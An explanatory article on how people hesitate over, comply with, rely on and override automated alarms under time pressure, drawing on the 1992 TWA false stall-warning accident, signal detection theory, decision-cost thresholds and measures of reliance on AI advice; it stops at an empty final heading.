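# Human hesitation and override of automated alarms under time pressure

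## What it means to hesitate, halt or override

Automated systems monitor for danger in cockpits, control rooms, hospitals, cars and computer networks. When a system detects something, a person often has only seconds or minutes to decide whether to obey it, check it, ignore it or stop it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined these choices for decades. Psychologists who study fear and emergencies have examined whether people under threat are slow to act in the first place. Both fields study the idea that people hesitate when warned of danger, and testing that idea requires defining hesitation carefully.

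On 30 July 1992, a Trans World Airlines jet with 292 people on board had just lifted off from John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York when its control column began to shake. This was the stall warning, which signals that the wing may be close to losing its lift. The first officer, who was flying, said "Gettin' a stall" and 1.4 seconds later handed the aircraft to the captain. In the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Aborted Takeoff Shortly After Liftoff* (1993), the captain says he had a split second to choose between climbing and landing again, saw a good deal of runway ahead, and landed. The jet had been in the air for about six seconds and reached about 16 feet. It came down hard, about 71,000 pounds above its maximum landing weight. A spar in the right wing broke, and fire destroyed the aircraft. Everyone got out, ten of them with injuries.

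A faulty sensor had set off a false warning, and the aircraft had ample speed to climb away. Several other crews had met false stall warnings at lift-off and flown on, one of them in the same aircraft less than a month earlier. These pilots believed the warning because the aircraft seemed to be sinking. The investigators concluded that the first officer had caused that feeling when he relaxed his pull on the column or pushed it forward, as pilots naturally do when they expect a stall, and the aircraft actually stopped climbing.

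### What doing nothing amounts to

The stall warning alerted the pilots but did not control the plane. Many automated systems do more than warn, and a person's inaction means something different with those systems.

When an alarm calls for action, as a stall warning or a smoke detector does, doing nothing in effect overrides it. The person may have judged the alarm false, missed it, or still been thinking when time ran out. In each case the alarm goes unanswered, which is harmless if it was false but can be fatal if it was real.

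When a machine is about to act and a person can stop it, doing nothing amounts to complying with it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker when its supervisor hits the stop button. If the supervisor had done nothing, the robot would have carried on, whether or not the supervisor agreed with what it was doing.

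When a machine flags an action and holds it for a person's approval, the action does not happen if the person does nothing. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, may show an approval prompt before it deletes a folder. Responses to this prompt are hard to classify because it can contain both the agent's proposal to delete the folder and a safeguard's warning that the deletion may be dangerous. A user who approves the deletion accepts the proposal but overrides the warning, while a user who does nothing does the opposite. A figure for how often users "override" such a system therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two they went against.

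The last two arrangements can differ only in what happens when a prompt times out, and the wording on the screen could be identical. If the system treats thirty seconds without a response as approval, the person can only stop the action, whereas if it treats them as refusal, the action goes ahead only if the person approves it.

Someone who is slow to act under any kind of pressure will seem to disobey an alarm, obey a robot and treat an approval prompt with caution, even if their attitude towards machines stays the same. So if fear makes people hesitate in the face of danger, we should expect them to leave alarms unanswered, but also to fail to stop machines in time.

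### Compliance, reliance and override

The standard terms for obeying an alarm system, compliance and reliance, come from the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), he gave students a sorting task that resembled controlling a production process, with a warning indicator to help them. The students only partly adjusted to how valid the indicator was, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. Meyer suggested from these results that compliance and reliance might be two dimensions of trust in a warning system, and he explained the distinction at length in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

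Compliance is acting as an alarm advises when it sounds, and reliance is carrying on without checking while the system is silent. The later article uses the example of a simplified cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice as soon as the warning comes on, and relies on the warning by giving the carburettor no thought while it stays off. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, write that a compliant operator quickly switches attention to the alarm, while a reliant one attends to other work during the quiet periods.

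It is useful to distinguish compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) from reliance (leaving the aid unwatched while it is silent) because different faults weaken them. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) explain in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* that false alarms make people respond more slowly and, in extreme cases, stop responding (the cry-wolf effect), whereas missed dangers make people go back to watching the raw data. The effects are not entirely separate, though. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that an aid prone to false alarms also reduced people's reliance on it.

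An override is any decision against the system's output, whether by dismissing its alarm, refusing its advice or halting its action. Halting means stopping an action that the system is carrying out or is about to carry out. Every halt is therefore an override, but a pilot who ignores a warning and flies on has overridden the system without halting anything. These terms apply whether or not the person was right, so a person who complies with a false alarm has still complied.

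The New York crew do not fit this vocabulary neatly. They believed the warning, but the captain closed the thrust levers instead of following the drill for a near-stall, which is to add engine thrust and change the angle of the nose in a controlled way. The NTSB judged that following the drill could have prevented the accident. Overriding the warning and continuing the climb would also have been safe. The captain would count as compliant in a study that recorded only whether pilots believed the alarm, but not in one that recorded what they did with the thrust levers.

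Hesitation is the delay between a signal and the response to it. It includes cases where no response comes before the deadline. The term describes only the timing, not the cause. A recording can show the same three-second delay whether the pilot was reading the airspeed indicator, had not noticed the warning or had frozen. Freezing is a bodily state under threat in which movement is reduced and the heart slows.

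Delay is not always a fault, either. In the New York case, the lights that indicate a failure in the stall warning system would have come on up to two seconds after lift-off, by which time the crew were already reacting. Waiting might have helped them, but probably not much, because the lights were hard for the pilots to see and their labels did not readily suggest that fault. A pause helps only if useful information arrives during it and the person can recognise that information. The airspeed indicator would have helped the crew more, and it was available immediately.

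### How many alarms are true

Whether a person should believe an alarm depends partly on how often it is wrong. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and machines distinguish signals from noise, sorts the outcomes into four types. A hit is an alarm when there is a real danger, and a false alarm is an alarm when there is none. A miss is a real danger with no alarm, and a correct rejection is the absence of an alarm when there is no danger.

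Suppose that danger is present 1% of the time, which is its base rate. Suppose also that the system detects 95% of dangers and sounds a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no danger. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Danger | 95 hits | 5 misses | 100 |
| No danger | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

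The predictive value of the alarm, the share of alarms that are true, is 95 divided by 590, or about 16%. Roughly five alarms in six are false, even though the system correctly classifies 95% of dangerous cases and 95% of safe ones. Safe cases outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so false alarms from just 5% of them far outnumber the true alarms.

The alarm is still useful. It raises the chance of danger from 1% to 16%, and its silence lowers that chance to about one in 1,900. Whether 16% is enough to act on depends on how the harm from a miss compares with the harm from a needless response. A second check of the same quality that also pointed to danger would raise the figure to about 78%, but only if its errors were independent of the alarm's. The sinking feeling in the New York cockpit was not an independent check, because the crew's reaction to the alarm had produced it.

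Catching more dangers does little for the predictive value. If the system caught every danger but kept its 5% false alarm rate, still only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting false alarms helps much more, but unless the sensors improve, the system will also miss more dangers. Signal detection theory distinguishes a detector's sensitivity (how well it tells danger from safety) from its response bias (how readily it sounds). In the simplest version of the theory, the readings for danger and for safety form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The system in the example has a d′ of about 3.3. If its designers keep the same sensors and raise the alarm threshold until only 1% of safe cases set it off, the predictive value rises to about 46%, but the system misses 17 dangers in every hundred instead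 of 5. Onnasch and colleagues note that designers tend to prefer false alarms to misses and therefore set thresholds very low.

Sensitivity and response bias also describe people. Someone who responds to every alarm never ignores a true one, but shows no ability to tell true alarms from false ones.

How far a detector's warnings can be trusted also depends on how common the danger is. The better of two systems that Douer and Meyer built for a laboratory task detected 87% of defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of good ones. Because 40% of the items were defective, 82% of its warnings were true. If the same system were used where danger is present 1% of the time, only about 6% of its warnings would be true. Experiments often make danger common so that volunteers see enough of it in an hour. A volunteer's readiness to comply may be quite reasonable under those conditions but tell us little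 about a control room where real emergencies are rare.

### What a person needs in order to intervene

Anyone who counts overrides assumes that the person could have done otherwise. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: the power to make a difference to the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help, the self-control to choose a course and follow it through, and the intention to reduce the risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these into more practical requirements. For someone facing an alarm and a deadline, they amount to authority, skill, an understanding of the situation, a working control and enough time.

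The first officer in the New York cockpit began to reject the takeoff by letting the column move forward, although at TWA, as at almost all airlines, only the captain had the authority to do so. The captain then took over an aircraft that was already descending. Both pilots had met every training requirement, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1993), but the airline had not taught them how to handle a false warning during takeoff. In the simulator, first officers practised ordering rejected takeoffs, which the airline's procedures did not allow on a real flight.

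To understand a situation, a person must have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate requirements, and the New York crew failed to meet the third. The captain had just called out the takeoff speeds himself, but neither pilot concluded from them that the wing could not be stalling.

A control may also be missing, or only appear to work. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases such as a broken stop button, or a workplace that disregards whatever the supervisor does. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. Stopping a whole production line is expensive, for example, but a supervisor who holds back for that reason has still made a choice. People seem to feel whether they have a real choice. In an experiment on the oversight of drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants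 who lacked a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one.

Authority and a good stop button are of little use to someone who has not had time to understand what is happening. Very short deadlines also make it unclear whether the person decides anything. Sterz and colleagues count the supervisor's reflexive slam on the stop button as a real decision, made in a split second and carried through. They concede that it could instead be called an instinctive jolt, in which case the supervisor would fail their condition of self-control. The same doubt applies to a person who freezes, though on either reading it would be odd to say that someone who cannot move chose to override an alarm.

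A person can meet all of these requirements and still do no better than the machine. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, 60 students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, with a red or green indicator to help them. The researchers measured how much of each student's choice was the student's own, defined as the share of uncertainty about the choice that remained after the indicator's colour was known. For students who could barely tell the groups apart and had the better indicator, the ideal share was 12%. The actual share averaged 46%, and these students were less accurate than the indicator alone. They had up to 30 seconds for each rectangle and faced no threat, so neither haste nor fear explains why they overrode the indicator so often.

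## When acting, checking or ignoring is the right choice

Responding every time an alarm sounds can be the right choice even if the alarm is right only 16% of the time. If we know how bad a needless response and an ignored danger would each be, we can use simple arithmetic to judge whether a person was right to act, pause or do nothing, whatever the outcome.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real once the alarm has sounded, which is the alarm's predictive value. A needless response costs C_F. Ignoring a real danger costs C_M, counted as the extra harm compared with responding. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_F on average, because the response is wasted only when there is no danger. Ignoring the alarm costs p × C_M. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to:

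p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a needless response does 1 unit of harm and an ignored danger does 20. The threshold for acting is then a 1/21 chance of danger, or about 5%. For the alarm with a predictive value of 16%, acting does 0.84 units of harm on average and ignoring does 3.2. The person should act, even though about five in six responses will be unnecessary.

Doctors and weather forecasters use the same rule in other notations. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the medical version, which the physicians Pauker and Kassirer developed. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting C_M for B and C_F for H gives the formula above. Forecasters set the threshold by dividing the cost of precautions by the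 loss they would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 lose $60 in total, while a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and the villagers should tolerate up to nine false alarms in ten, though in the fable they lose patience after two or three.

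People usually have some evidence besides the alarm, such as an instrument reading or a strange noise. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) sets out how a person should combine the two. In the running example, the odds after an alarm are 5.2 to 1 against danger, but ignoring a real danger is 20 times as bad as responding needlessly, so the person should act unless their own evidence favours safety by about 4 to 1. If there is no alarm, they should act only if their own evidence favours danger by about 94 to 1. Overriding an alarm can therefore be the right choice, but only if the evidence against it is strong enough and independent of the alarm.

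### What a check is worth

Suppose the person can check before deciding, and the check is always right. Checking delays the response, which does extra harm L only if the danger is real. The average harm from checking is then p × L, or 0.16 L for the example alarm. The average harm from acting at once is 0.84, so checking is better only while L is below about 5.2, which is about a quarter of the harm done by ignoring a real danger.

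The table repeats the calculation for other predictive values, with the same costs of 1 and 20. The predictive value of the previous section's example system rises to 46% when its designers raise the alarm threshold, and to 78% when an independent second check also indicates danger.

| Predictive value | Average cost of acting | Average cost of ignoring | Checking is cheapest while L is below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
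| 2% | 0.98 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 16% | 0.84 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 46% | 0.54 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 78% | 0.22 | 15.6 | 0.3 |

The more likely an alarm is to be correct, the less a person should delay responding. Hesitating is rational when the alarm is often false, a needless response has serious consequences, and a short delay does little damage, as long as the person uses the delay to check whether the alarm is real.

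A deadline makes checking riskier. Suppose a check does no harm if it finishes in time but is as bad as ignoring the alarm if it finishes late. If the chance of finishing late is r, then L is 20r, and checking beats acting at once only while r is below about 26%. When the deadline is known exactly, checking is an option only if the check and the response both fit before it. If the danger will strike in ten seconds and the response takes four, a five-second check fits but a seven-second one does not. Without time for a check, the person can only act or ignore the alarm, and at 16% they should act.

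Checks also take attention away from other work, whether or not the danger is real. If each check causes a fixed loss k and the delay does no harm, checking is best when p is between k / C_M and 1 − k / C_F. With k at 0.5, the range is 2.5% to 50%. Ignoring the alarm is better below this range, and acting without checking is better above it. Pauker and Kassirer derived similar limits for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

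A check can cost more than it saves. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) considers a control room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and can be cleaned. Going to check an empty container wastes 750 shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040, so the operator should check only if the chance of finding milk exceeds about 13%. The alert is so accurate that the chance stays below 13% even when the operator suspects a false alert, so the best policy is always to start cleaning.

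People sometimes keep checking alarms when checking loses them more than it gains. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) had 125 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while an unreliable aid warned them of threats in a set of images. Looking at the images showed them for certain whether there was a threat, but it lost them an average of 3.97 points in the joystick task, and a correct answer about a threat earned 5 points at most. A formula that Schuler takes from Yang (2024) implies that the students should never have checked. They checked between 40% and 85% of alarms, depending on the aid's reliability and how long they had used it. Some of this checking may have been sensible, because nobody had told the students how reliable the aid was and checking was one way to find out. Schuler also estimated the loss of points by comparing trials on which students chose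 to check with trials on which they did not, and those trials may have differed in other ways. Even so, the students were under no threat, so people can delay a good deal after alarms without being afraid.

### Gathering evidence against a deadline

A person checking an alarm usually gathers unreliable clues one at a time and has to judge when they have seen enough. In evidence-accumulation models of this process, each clue moves the person's belief towards danger or safety, and the person commits once the belief reaches an upper or lower bound. A cautious person sets the bounds far apart.

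Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, simulated clues that work like tosses of a biased coin. The coin lands heads 55% of the time if one hypothesis is true and 45% of the time if the other is. Waiting for a smaller lead of heads or tails makes decisions faster but less accurate. A person who starts with no preference and waits until either is ahead by 11 will need 88 tosses on average and be wrong 10% of the time. If they wait for a lead of only 5, they will need 23 tosses on average but be wrong 27% of the time. When the person decides, the chance of error is the remaining probability of the hypothesis they reject.

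When there is no deadline and the clues are of constant quality, the best policy is to keep the bounds fixed. Frazier and Yu prove that with a deadline, the bounds should move towards each other until they meet. Waiting for another clue takes time and risks the deadline arriving first. As that risk grows, waiting is worthwhile only for someone who is increasingly unsure. Someone who follows this policy therefore makes their slowest decisions on the weakest evidence. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, add that people should begin to narrow the bounds earlier when the deadline is shorter or when they are less sure when it will fall.

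People do behave roughly like this. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* (Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis, 2016), 21 volunteers judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. With no time limit, the median response took 1.19 seconds and 86.8% of answers were right. With a limit of 1.4 seconds, and a penalty for missing it ten times as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, the median fell to 0.70 seconds and accuracy to 77.8%. The volunteers almost never missed the deadline, but the answers they gave close to it were no better than guesses. They gradually lowered the amount of evidence they required throughout each trial, whereas the best policy would have been to keep it high until late and then lower it steeply.

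Frazier and Yu treat both kinds of wrong answer as equally bad, so in their model the bounds meet at 50%. If ignoring a danger is 20 times as bad as responding needlessly, the bounds should meet at the 5% threshold, and someone who runs out of time while believing there is a 16% chance of danger should act. Time pressure by itself gives people a reason to respond sooner and on less evidence. A sensible adjustment to the deadline would therefore not explain why someone in danger responded late, or not at all, when they could have acted.

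The proof does not hold if missing the deadline is less harmful than guessing. Waiting can then become more attractive as time runs out. For example, if a system treats silence as refusal, a user who is inclined to refuse an AI agent's request loses nothing by letting the approval prompt expire. In the log, this would look like hesitation, although the user may have decided at once.

### Stopping an action already under way

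Someone who wants to halt a machine has to act before the machine finishes. Psychologists use the stop-signal task to study a similar race inside a single person. A volunteer presses a key as quickly as possible whenever an arrow appears. On some trials a tone sounds shortly after the arrow, and the volunteer must not press the key. In the standard explanation, the race model, the arrow starts a "go" process and the tone starts a "stop" process. The two run independently, and the volunteer presses the key only if the go process finishes first.

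If the tone comes 200 milliseconds after the arrow and the stop process takes 220 milliseconds, which is typical for healthy young adults, the stop process finishes 420 milliseconds after the arrow. The volunteer will hold back only presses that would have come later than that. Researchers calculate the stopping time indirectly, because a successful stop leaves no movement to measure. They adjust the delay before the tone until volunteers stop on half the trials, then subtract that delay from the median time of an ordinary press. If the median press takes 420 milliseconds and the delay is 200, stopping takes 220.

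Stopping is this fast because the tone always means the same thing. The volunteers decided to obey it before the trial began, so they had nothing to weigh up when it sounded. Murphy and colleagues' volunteers took about five times as long as this to judge something as simple as the direction of some dots when they had no time limit.

A supervisor usually has to notice the alarm, understand it, decide, and press a button, and then the machine needs time to stop. Suppose an AI agent starts deleting files three seconds after a warning appears. If the user needs one second to notice the warning, four to read it and decide, and half a second to click, they will be two and a half seconds late. Clicking faster would save at most half a second. An earlier warning would help, and so would deciding in advance to stop the agent whenever that warning appears. With the costs used above, the cost threshold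 is 5%, so such a rule makes sense for any warning that is right more often than that.

It also helps if the agent can pause and resume without losing work. If that reduces the harm of a needless halt from 1 to 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.5%, and the user can then check without a deadline.

The stop-signal task also differs from halting a machine in that volunteers hold back a movement, while a supervisor has to make one. A person who stops their own hand quickly will not necessarily be quick to hit a stop button. Freezing, which reduces movement, might even help volunteers in the laboratory task but make it harder for a supervisor to halt a machine.

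### What follows for compliance and reliance

If the predictive value and the losses from each kind of error stay the same, and the person has no other evidence, they should respond either to every alarm or to none. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, contrast this "extreme responding" with probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true. A person who matched by responding to a random 16% of the example system's alarms would lose 2.8 on average, over three times the loss from responding to all of them.

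Manzey and colleagues expected people who can check alarms to do so most often when the alarms are right half the time, because uncertainty is then greatest. But checking is most useful at that point only if ignoring a real danger and responding to a false alarm are equally harmful. Suppose ignoring a real danger is 20 times as harmful, and count one needless response as one unit of harm. A perfect check that takes no time or effort then prevents an average of 0.95 units per alarm when 5% of alarms are real, but only 0.5 when half are. Where accidents are very harmful, the alarms most worth checking are therefore ones that are probably false.

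In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence means safety. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with 60 students who looked for a target digit in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. As the theory predicts, the students' compliance with red cues did not depend on how trustworthy the green ones were. But their reliance on green cues depended on the red ones. When only 75% of red cues were right, the students made no use of green cues, although 90% of those were right. Dixon and colleagues had reported a similar asymmetry with aids that made only one kind of error, but here the aids made both kinds, and the students received feedback after every image. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm,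 so any fault in the system makes them more cautious.

People also tend to give an aid too little weight. Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments in which people changed their standard of evidence in the right direction, but not far enough, when the base rate, the payoffs or an aid's signal changed. This matters most when the aid is much better than the person. If the aid has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and the person a sensitivity of 1, the best possible combination reaches only 2.06. The person's own judgement therefore adds almost nothing, and trusting it too much can make performance much worse.

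### Blame, unknown costs and unreliable estimates

Meyer and Kuchar assume that a mistake harms the operator and the organisation equally. In practice, an operator may be blamed for a needless shutdown, while the whole plant shares the benefit of avoiding an accident. If blame adds 9 units to the operator's loss from a needless response, the operator's threshold rises from 5% to 33%. The operator is then better off ignoring an alarm that is right 16% of the time, although the plant is better off if the operator responds. Fear of being blamed for ignoring an alarm would lower the threshold instead.

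The losses assigned to each outcome are often guesses, and sometimes the decision depends on them. If ignoring the danger means a loss of 5 units instead of 20, the expected loss is 0.84 for acting on the example alarm and 0.80 for ignoring it, so ignoring becomes slightly better. People who receive the same warning may also face different losses. Roulston and Smith point out that forecasters who issue a warning without a probability are assuming what those losses are for everyone who receives it.

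Operators may not know an alarm's predictive value, and they learn it slowly from experience. If 16% of alarms are true, the first five have a 42% chance of all being false. An operator who concludes from those five that the system is worthless will stop responding to alarms that are worth acting on.

Designers who expect false alarms to reduce compliance can choose to warn less often. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, precautions cost little and people comply less when warnings go out at lower probabilities. The best policy there is to warn only when the event is at least 58% likely, even though people who always complied would benefit from warnings at much lower probabilities. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. But Roulston and Smith chose their formula for the effect of false alarms on compliance because it made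 the mathematics easy, and they acknowledge that the real effect is poorly understood.

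## How override behaviour is measured

The simplest measure of how people treat alarms is the number they override, but two operators with the same count can behave very differently. Suppose operators A and B each receive 100 alarms, of which 20 are true, and each overrides 80. Operator A responds to 18 true alarms and 2 false ones, while operator B responds to 4 true alarms and 16 false ones.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
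|---|---:|---:|
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share of true alarms responded to (H) | 90% | 20% |
| Share of false alarms responded to (F) | 2.5% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.2 | 0 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 97.5% | 80% |

### Override and compliance rates

The override rate is the number of alarms a person overrides divided by the number they receive. The compliance rate is the share they act on as advised, which is 20% for both operators. Operator A dealt with nearly all the real dangers, whereas operator B did no better than someone picking 20 alarms at random. Neither rate shows this difference, because neither depends on which alarms were true.

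The rates also depend on what researchers count as a response. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, had 56 volunteers run a simulated chemical plant. When a red light marked a container as faulty, they could click "repair". Containers arrived every eight seconds, and the volunteers were also ordering chemicals. The response rate was the share of alarms followed by a click on "repair". Volunteers who dismissed an alarm, were busy with an order or ran out of time would all have counted as ignoring it.

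### Response times and missing responses

Response time runs from the start of a signal to the person's response. Researchers have to decide what counts as the start of the response, since a driver's foot leaves the accelerator well before the car slows down. They also have to decide how to treat cases where the person never responds.

Suppose a person has ten seconds to respond to each of ten alarms. They respond to seven after four seconds each and do not respond to the other three. The average for the answered alarms is four seconds. Counting each missing response as ten seconds raises the average to 5.8, which is probably still too low, because the person might have needed much longer. If researchers leave out the missing responses, the average will not change for someone who freezes more often but is otherwise as quick as before. A shorter deadline can also make people look faster, because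 their slowest responses are excluded.

Statisticians call a time "censored" when they know only that it exceeds some limit. Researchers can handle such times with methods for analysing survival after medical treatment, which estimate what share of people have responded after one second, two seconds and so on. They can also use the median if more than half of the responses arrive in time. But these methods can mislead if the missing responses include deliberate dismissals, since someone who has already rejected an alarm is no longer preparing to respond. A "dismiss" button helps to distinguish dismissals from slow responses.

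A long response time does not show how the person used the time, either. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 volunteers to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. An AI system advised them and was wrong about 12 of the 40 pictures. One group was told that the disease was life-threatening and stood to lose a larger bonus for inaccurate diagnoses. This group took longer to decide. In the other group, volunteers were more likely to keep their own judgement, right or wrong, when they decided more slowly. In the high-stakes group, volunteers were no more likely to keep a correct judgement against wrong advice when they decided more slowly. Johnson describes this as growing deference to the AI over time, but the coefficients in the statistical model roughly cancel out, which suggests that the extra time made no difference.

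### Sensitivity and response bias

To apply signal detection theory to a person, researchers treat the true alarms as signals and the false ones as noise. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For operator A, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.025) is −1.96, so d′ is 3.24 and c is 0.34. For operator B, both values of z are −0.84, so d′ is 0 and c is 0.84. c is positive when the person is reluctant to respond and negative when they respond readily.

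The two problems have different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so trying to sharpen the inspectors' eyesight or attention would fail.

The percentage of correct decisions does not separate sensitivity from bias. Suppose two reviewers each check 50 dangerous actions and 50 safe ones. The first stops 90% of the dangerous actions and 30% of the safe ones, while the second stops 70% and 10%. Both are right 80% of the time and have a d′ of 1.8, but the first has a c of −0.38 and the second a c of +0.38. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two ways of presenting AI support can lead to equal performance but different response biases, and that expertise does not prevent this effect.

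The best value of c depends on how common true alarms are and how much harm each error does, so a high c is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose again that a needless response does 1 unit of harm and an ignored danger does 20. Someone with operator A's sensitivity should then aim for a c of about −0.5, which means responding to nearly all the true alarms and about ten of the false ones. That would do about 17 units of harm on average, compared with the 42 that operator A did. Operator A is good at recognising true alarms but responds too rarely. Operator B did 336 units of harm and could have cut this to 80 by responding to every alarm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates two losses, one caused by following a system too much or too little and the other by failing to tell good advice from bad. It compares both with the performance of a rational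 person facing the same task.

The sign of c depends on what researchers define as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal and accepting it as the response, so people who accept most advice have a negative c. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a search for signs of risk. If risk is the signal and objecting is the response, people who let most outputs pass have a positive c.

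Missing responses distort these measures too. Suppose operator A judges alarms as well as before but freezes on half of those they would otherwise have responded to, whether true or false. Operator A now responds to 9 true alarms and 1 false one. As expected, c rises to about 1.2, but d′ falls from 3.2 to 2.1. A researcher could conclude that fear had impaired the operator's judgement when it had only prevented some of the responses. To avoid this mistake, studies of people under threat need to record non-responses separately from dismissals.

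Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot use yes-or-no decisions to test the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers can test it by asking people how sure they are, which also lets them measure sensitivity without that assumption.

### The share of overrides judged appropriate

Another method is to have experts review overrides afterwards and decide which were appropriate, as researchers often do with hospital alerts. If the experts judge only whether there was a real danger, 78 of operator A's 80 overrides were appropriate, as were 64 of operator B's. Operator B was guessing, but still scored 80% because 80 of the 100 alarms were false. Someone who overrode every alarm without looking would get the same score. The score means little without the share of alarms that were false, and it leaves out the alarms that people obeyed.

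Reviewers may instead ask whether an override was reasonable given what the person knew, which can differ from whether it was correct. For example, a pilot who flies on after a false stall warning without checking the airspeed has made the right decision carelessly. Reviewers who know how a case ended may also find it hard to keep the result from influencing their judgement.

### Weight of advice and appropriate reliance

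Some systems offer an estimate instead of an alarm. Researchers can then measure how far it moves a person's own estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. If an operator estimates a tank's temperature at 200 °C, the system gives 300 °C and the operator settles on 225 °C, the weight is 25/100, or 0.25. It is 0 if the operator ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. It is negative if they move away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matches their first estimate. Researchers have used the measure with pathologists, for example. An average of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it. The measure also does not show whether the advice was correct.

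To use this measure, researchers need each participant's answer from before the advice arrived. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used the standard procedure, the judge-advisor system. In one task, volunteers read a profile of a person, predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and stated their confidence. They then read a prediction and explanation from one or more AI advisers, identified the features each explanation mentioned to show they had read it, and gave a final answer.

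The switch fraction is the equivalent of the weight of advice for yes-or-no answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. The agreement fraction, which is the share of all final answers that match the system's, is less informative because people may agree with a system without relying on it.

Neither fraction shows whether people were right to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people end up with the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

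Suppose a person's first answer is wrong and the advice is correct in 20 cases, and they switch to the advice in 15 of them. In another 10 cases, their first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and they keep their answer in 4. Their RAIR is 75% and their RSR is 40%. Someone who always took the advice would score 100% and 0%, and someone who never did would score 0% and 100%, so neither number means much alone. Together, they show that the quality of the advice made little difference to this person, who accepted 75% of the correct advice they disagreed with and 60% of the wrong advice.

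An older measure, over-reliance, is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person's final answer is also wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 13 used this measure and 10 used RAIR. They point out that people can be counted as over-reliant when they independently made the same mistake as the system. Johnson could calculate over-reliance even for a round in which the volunteers saw no AI advice.

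A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead, because when a system is usually right, people can raise the score just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the overall score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points but did not measurably help participants tell good advice from bad. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

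Asking for a first answer makes the task less realistic, because people dealing with real alarms rarely commit themselves beforehand, and it may also make them more reluctant to change their minds. Johnson avoided this by showing the same pictures twice in different orders, first without advice and then with it. Volunteers in pilot studies did not notice the repetition. But people sometimes give different answers when asked the same hard question twice, so some apparent switches towards the advice may not have been caused by it.

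### Measures for people supervising AI agents

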